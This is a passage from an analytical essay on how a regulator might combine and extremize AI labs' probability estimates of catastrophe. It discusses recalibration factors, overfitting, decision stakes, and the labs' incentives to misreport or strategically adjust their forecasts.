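The regulator needs a reference point as well as a factor. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* suggests estimating both from similar problems or from repeated forecasts of a recurring event. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* does something similar when it recalibrates single models with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. It chooses both numbers on training questions and keeps them fixed on test questions. The added number determines the reference point. For example, multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 and adding 1.1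 leaves a 10% estimate unchanged and moves all others away from 10%.

Without outcomes, the regulator also can't tell whether the labs are hedging. Satopää and colleagues explain in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that bias is an error relative to the base rate of the outcome, so nobody can estimate it from a single set of forecasts. A factor could also go out of date quickly because there are so few labs. One person's habits hardly affect the best factor in a tournament with thousands of forecasters, but a new safety team at one of three labs might change it.

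### Whether fitted factors only reflect hindsight

Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some factor other than 1 would almost always have improved them. Finding that factor afterwards doesn't show that it will work on new questions. Sevilla shared this worry and says he had no convincing answer until he read Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem, which doesn't cover log-odds.

Satopää and colleagues describe their one-parameter rule as robust against overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of one data set. A rule with a single adjustable number is less prone to this, but the data may not determine that number very well. Sevilla quotes an interval of 1.16 to 3.92 for the best factor on their geopolitical questions. The lower end would turn a 10% risk into 7.2%, and the upper end into 0.02%.

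The best reply to the hindsight objection is to fit a factor on some questions and test it on others. Fitted factors passed this test in *AIA Forecaster*, although the gain halved when the fitting questions came from a different benchmark. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, lost much more of its gain. It can adjust different parts of the probability scale by different amounts without reversing the order of any two forecasts. It improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1097 when fitted on the same benchmark, but only to 0.1134 when fitted on the other.

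An extremizing factor can also stop working as forecasters change. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 but much less so afterwards. Across about 200 questions, refitting the factor to the latest 100 resolved questions did only marginally better than simply averaging the log-odds.

Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, tested how well factors carry over to later forecasts of the eurozone economy, using a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters from 2001 to 2017. They used the outcomes of an earlier round to find the factor that would have worked best, then applied it to the next round with the same time horizon. The table shows the average Brier score before and after the correction, where 2 is the worst possible score.

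| Forecast for | Inflation | GDP growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

The correction reduced the error of current-year forecasts by about a third, but made almost all the longer forecasts worse. Part of the problem may be the wait for outcomes. A factor for five-year forecasts has to be estimated from forecasts made at least five years earlier, and conditions may have changed since then. For AI risk, those earlier forecasts would be about systems far weaker than today's.

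Satopää and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in geopolitical forecasts made only a month or two ahead. Recalibration sometimes added noise to these forecasts, especially for untrained teams, the group with the least data. The researchers suspect overfitting. For long-range questions, where forecasters tend to have little private evidence, they suggest giving forecasters relevant base rates and then averaging their probits without extremizing. Labs probably have more private evidence than these forecasters, since they can run their own tests on the systems in question.

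### Fitting on nearer questions

A regulator could ask the labs to forecast nearer-term events, such as whether a model will pass a stated capability threshold by June or cause a reportable incident within a year. It could then find the factor that works best on those questions and apply it to the catastrophe estimate. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes a new kind of forecasting tournament along similar lines that would still hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy.

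Risk analysts already use a related method to weight experts. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes scoring experts on "seed" questions from their own field and weighting their other answers accordingly. Researchers have tried to validate the method by splitting the seed questions into a training set and a test set. This can show whether good performance on some seed questions carries over to others, but not whether it carries over to a question nobody can score.

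Results from a large tournament on existential risk suggest that the choice of nearer questions would matter a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The forecasts came from 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and extremizing away from 50% would have improved those forecasts. But forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%.

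One of those outcomes was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Domain experts had put the probability at 8.6%, and extremizing by a factor of √3 would have cut that to 1.6%. A regulator that fitted a factor mainly to questions about rare events that didn't happen would choose a large one, while one that used questions about AI capabilities might choose a factor below 1. The scores can't show which set of questions is more like a catastrophe, so the regulator would have to judge that itself.

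The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Good short-term forecasters therefore had no shared view of existential risk that a regulator could use to check an extremized estimate. The finding doesn't directly test whether an extremizing factor that works for short-term questions also works for long-term ones.

A lab can also influence some of the outcomes, because it decides when to train a model and how hard to look for incidents. A lab that has forecast few incidents could make its forecast come true by looking less carefully. Questions that an independent evaluator resolves would be safer.

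The regulator would need many such questions. Suppose the pooled estimate is 10% on each of thirty questions, and the regulator wants to know whether the right factor is 1 or 1.78, which would turn 10% into 2%. It should expect three events if the factor is 1 and about 0.6 if it is 1.78. Exactly one event would be only 2.3 times as likely with a factor of 1.78 as with a factor of 1. The evidence is weaker still if the events tend to happen together, as they might if one advance lets several models pass their thresholds.

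### What a wrong factor costs

The regulator may not need to know the exact factor if it knows what is at stake. Suppose that proceeding with an irreversible step gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses 50 if it causes a catastrophe, while refusing gains and loses nothing. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of proceeding is

(1 − p) − 50p = 1 − 51p.

Proceeding therefore pays only if the risk is below 1/51, or about 2%.

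The labs' estimates pool to 10%, and extremizing by 2.5 lowers this to 0.4%. If 10% is right, a regulator that wrongly extremizes and proceeds loses 4.1 units in expectation. If 0.4% is right, a regulator that wrongly declines to extremize gives up an expected gain of about 0.8. Let q be the regulator's confidence that the extremized figure is right, with the plain figure as the only alternative. Proceeding pays if

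0.8q > 4.1(1 − q),

which requires q to be above about 84%.

The regulator gets the same answer by averaging the two risks, weighted by its confidence in each. If it thinks they are equally likely to be right, the risk is 5.2%, well above the 2% limit. It should average the probabilities here, even though it pools the labs' reports in log-odds. Averaging the log-odds of 10% and 0.4% would give about 2.1%, but these figures are two possible readings of the same reports, not reports from two forecasters with different evidence. The overall probability of catastrophe is therefore the weighted average of the two probabilities.

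In this example, any factor below 1.78 leaves the risk too high to proceed. A factor of 1.5, which suited ordinary teams in the Good Judgment Project, gives a risk of 3.6%, and √3 gives 2.2%. The regulator could therefore refuse without choosing among 1, 1.5 and √3.

The table shows how the result changes with the stakes. The last column compares the plain figure of 10% with the extremized figure of 0.4%.

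| Loss if catastrophic, for a gain of 1 if safe | Highest acceptable risk | Smallest factor that justifies proceeding | Confidence needed in the 0.4% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | None needed | None needed |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.05 | 9% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1.36 | 55% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1.78 | 84% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.10 | 94% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 2.41 | 99% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 2.60 | Proceeding never pays |

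The choice between 10% and 0.4% affects the decision only if the loss is between 9 and 243 times the gain. Proceeding is worthwhile at both probabilities if the loss is below that range, and at neither if it is above. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction may put the loss far above 243 times the gain from a single deployment, in which case extremizing wouldn't change their decision.

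These figures apply if the regulator has to choose now between proceeding and refusing for good. Suppose instead that it could first find out which estimate is right, perhaps by having a government institute compare the labs' evidence, and that the delay would reduce the gain by 0.1 if the step later went ahead. Waiting would be worse than proceeding by 0.1 if the extremized estimate of 0.4% is right, and better by 4.1 if 10% is right. The regulator would therefore need about 98% confidence in the extremized estimate to proceed at once.

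### When extremizing raises the estimate

The wrong factor can also cause needless delay. Suppose three labs each report a risk of 0.5%, and the regulator extremizes away from a base rate of 0.1% by a factor of 3. This gives 11%, so the regulator refuses. But if the estimates are above the base rate only because all three labs read the same paper, the risk is still 0.5%, and the regulator has given up an expected gain of 0.75.

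That loss could matter a great deal if the step would bring large medical benefits or reduce some other danger. But if the labs' evidence is separate and 11% is right, proceeding on the 0.5% figure has an expected loss of 4.7. With the same stakes as before, the regulator should proceed only if it is at least 86% confident in the plain figure.

So caution about catastrophe can sometimes favor extremizing. In the earlier example, a cautious regulator needed strong evidence before extremizing the estimate down to 0.4%, but here it needs strong evidence before rejecting the extremized figure.

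### How labs might respond

The calculations so far assume that the labs report what they believe. A lab that wants approval has a reason to report a lower risk, and extremizing away from 50% increases the effect of small changes in its report. Suppose three labs all believe the risk is 10%, and the regulator uses a factor of √3. If all three report honestly, the pooled estimate is 2.2% and the regulator refuses approval. If one lab reports 8% instead, the estimate falls to 1.9% and the regulator approves the step. With plain averaging of log-odds, the same lab would have to report 0.065% to get approval, which would be much harder to defend.

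A lab could also leave its estimate alone and argue for a larger factor. Raising the factor from √3 to 2 lowers the result from 2.2% to 1.2%, which would reverse the decision. To justify the larger factor, the lab might claim that its evidence is very different from its rivals'. If the regulator extremizes more when labs share less, a lab also has a reason to withhold its safety findings from rivals, which could make the rivals' systems more dangerous.

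Labs that think the factor is too large may adjust their reports to offset it. Suppose the three labs believe the risk is 10% and expect the regulator to extremize by 2.5. If all three report 29%, their adjustments cancel the correction and the final figure is 10%. If only one reports 29% and the others report 10%, the final figure is 1.2%. To raise the final figure to 10% alone, that lab would have to report 85%. A regulator that later looked at the original reports could easily mistake these adjustments for real disagreement about the risk.

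Rewarding accurate forecasts normally discourages this kind of misreporting, because rules like the Brier score give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. But if the regulator refuses the step, the question never resolves and the forecasts can't be scored. If it approves the step, a lab that believes the risk is 10% but reports 1% worsens its expected score by only 0.0081, and it expects to score better than an honest report would nine times out of ten. That penalty is a very weak deterrent compared with the commercial value of approval.

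### Fixing the rule and reporting a range

If the regulator fixes the rule before collecting the labs' estimates, arguments over the factor can't depend on those estimates. The rule would have to specify the question, the reference point, the factor and what happens if a lab refuses to answer. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can look for a reason to change one of these.

If the labs know the rule in advance, they can adjust their reports to it. The regulator could instead deposit the rule with an independent body and reveal it once all the estimates are in. This would make precise adjustments harder, at least the first time, though a lab that wants a lower pooled figure would still have a reason to report a lower estimate. Using the median would reduce a single lab's influence. If two labs report 10% and the third reports 8%, the median is still 10%.

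A rule fixed in advance can still use the wrong factor. A regulator that has little idea how much the labs' evidence overlaps could choose a range of plausible overlaps in advance and report the pooled estimate for each. In the Gaussian model's example of five labs at 10%, each using half of the evidence, overlaps of 90%, 80% and 60% gave pooled estimates of 7.2%, 4.5% and 0.5%. The estimate falls below the 2% limit only if the overlap is less than about 69%, so the regulator can focus on whether the overlap is above or below that level, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

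The range of risk estimates should come with a judgement of how likely each level of overlap is, because a lab that wants approval will point to the lowest estimate. If overlaps of 90%, 80% and 60% are equally likely, the average risk is 4.1%. The regulator should then refuse the step for now, even though one of the three estimates would justify going ahead.
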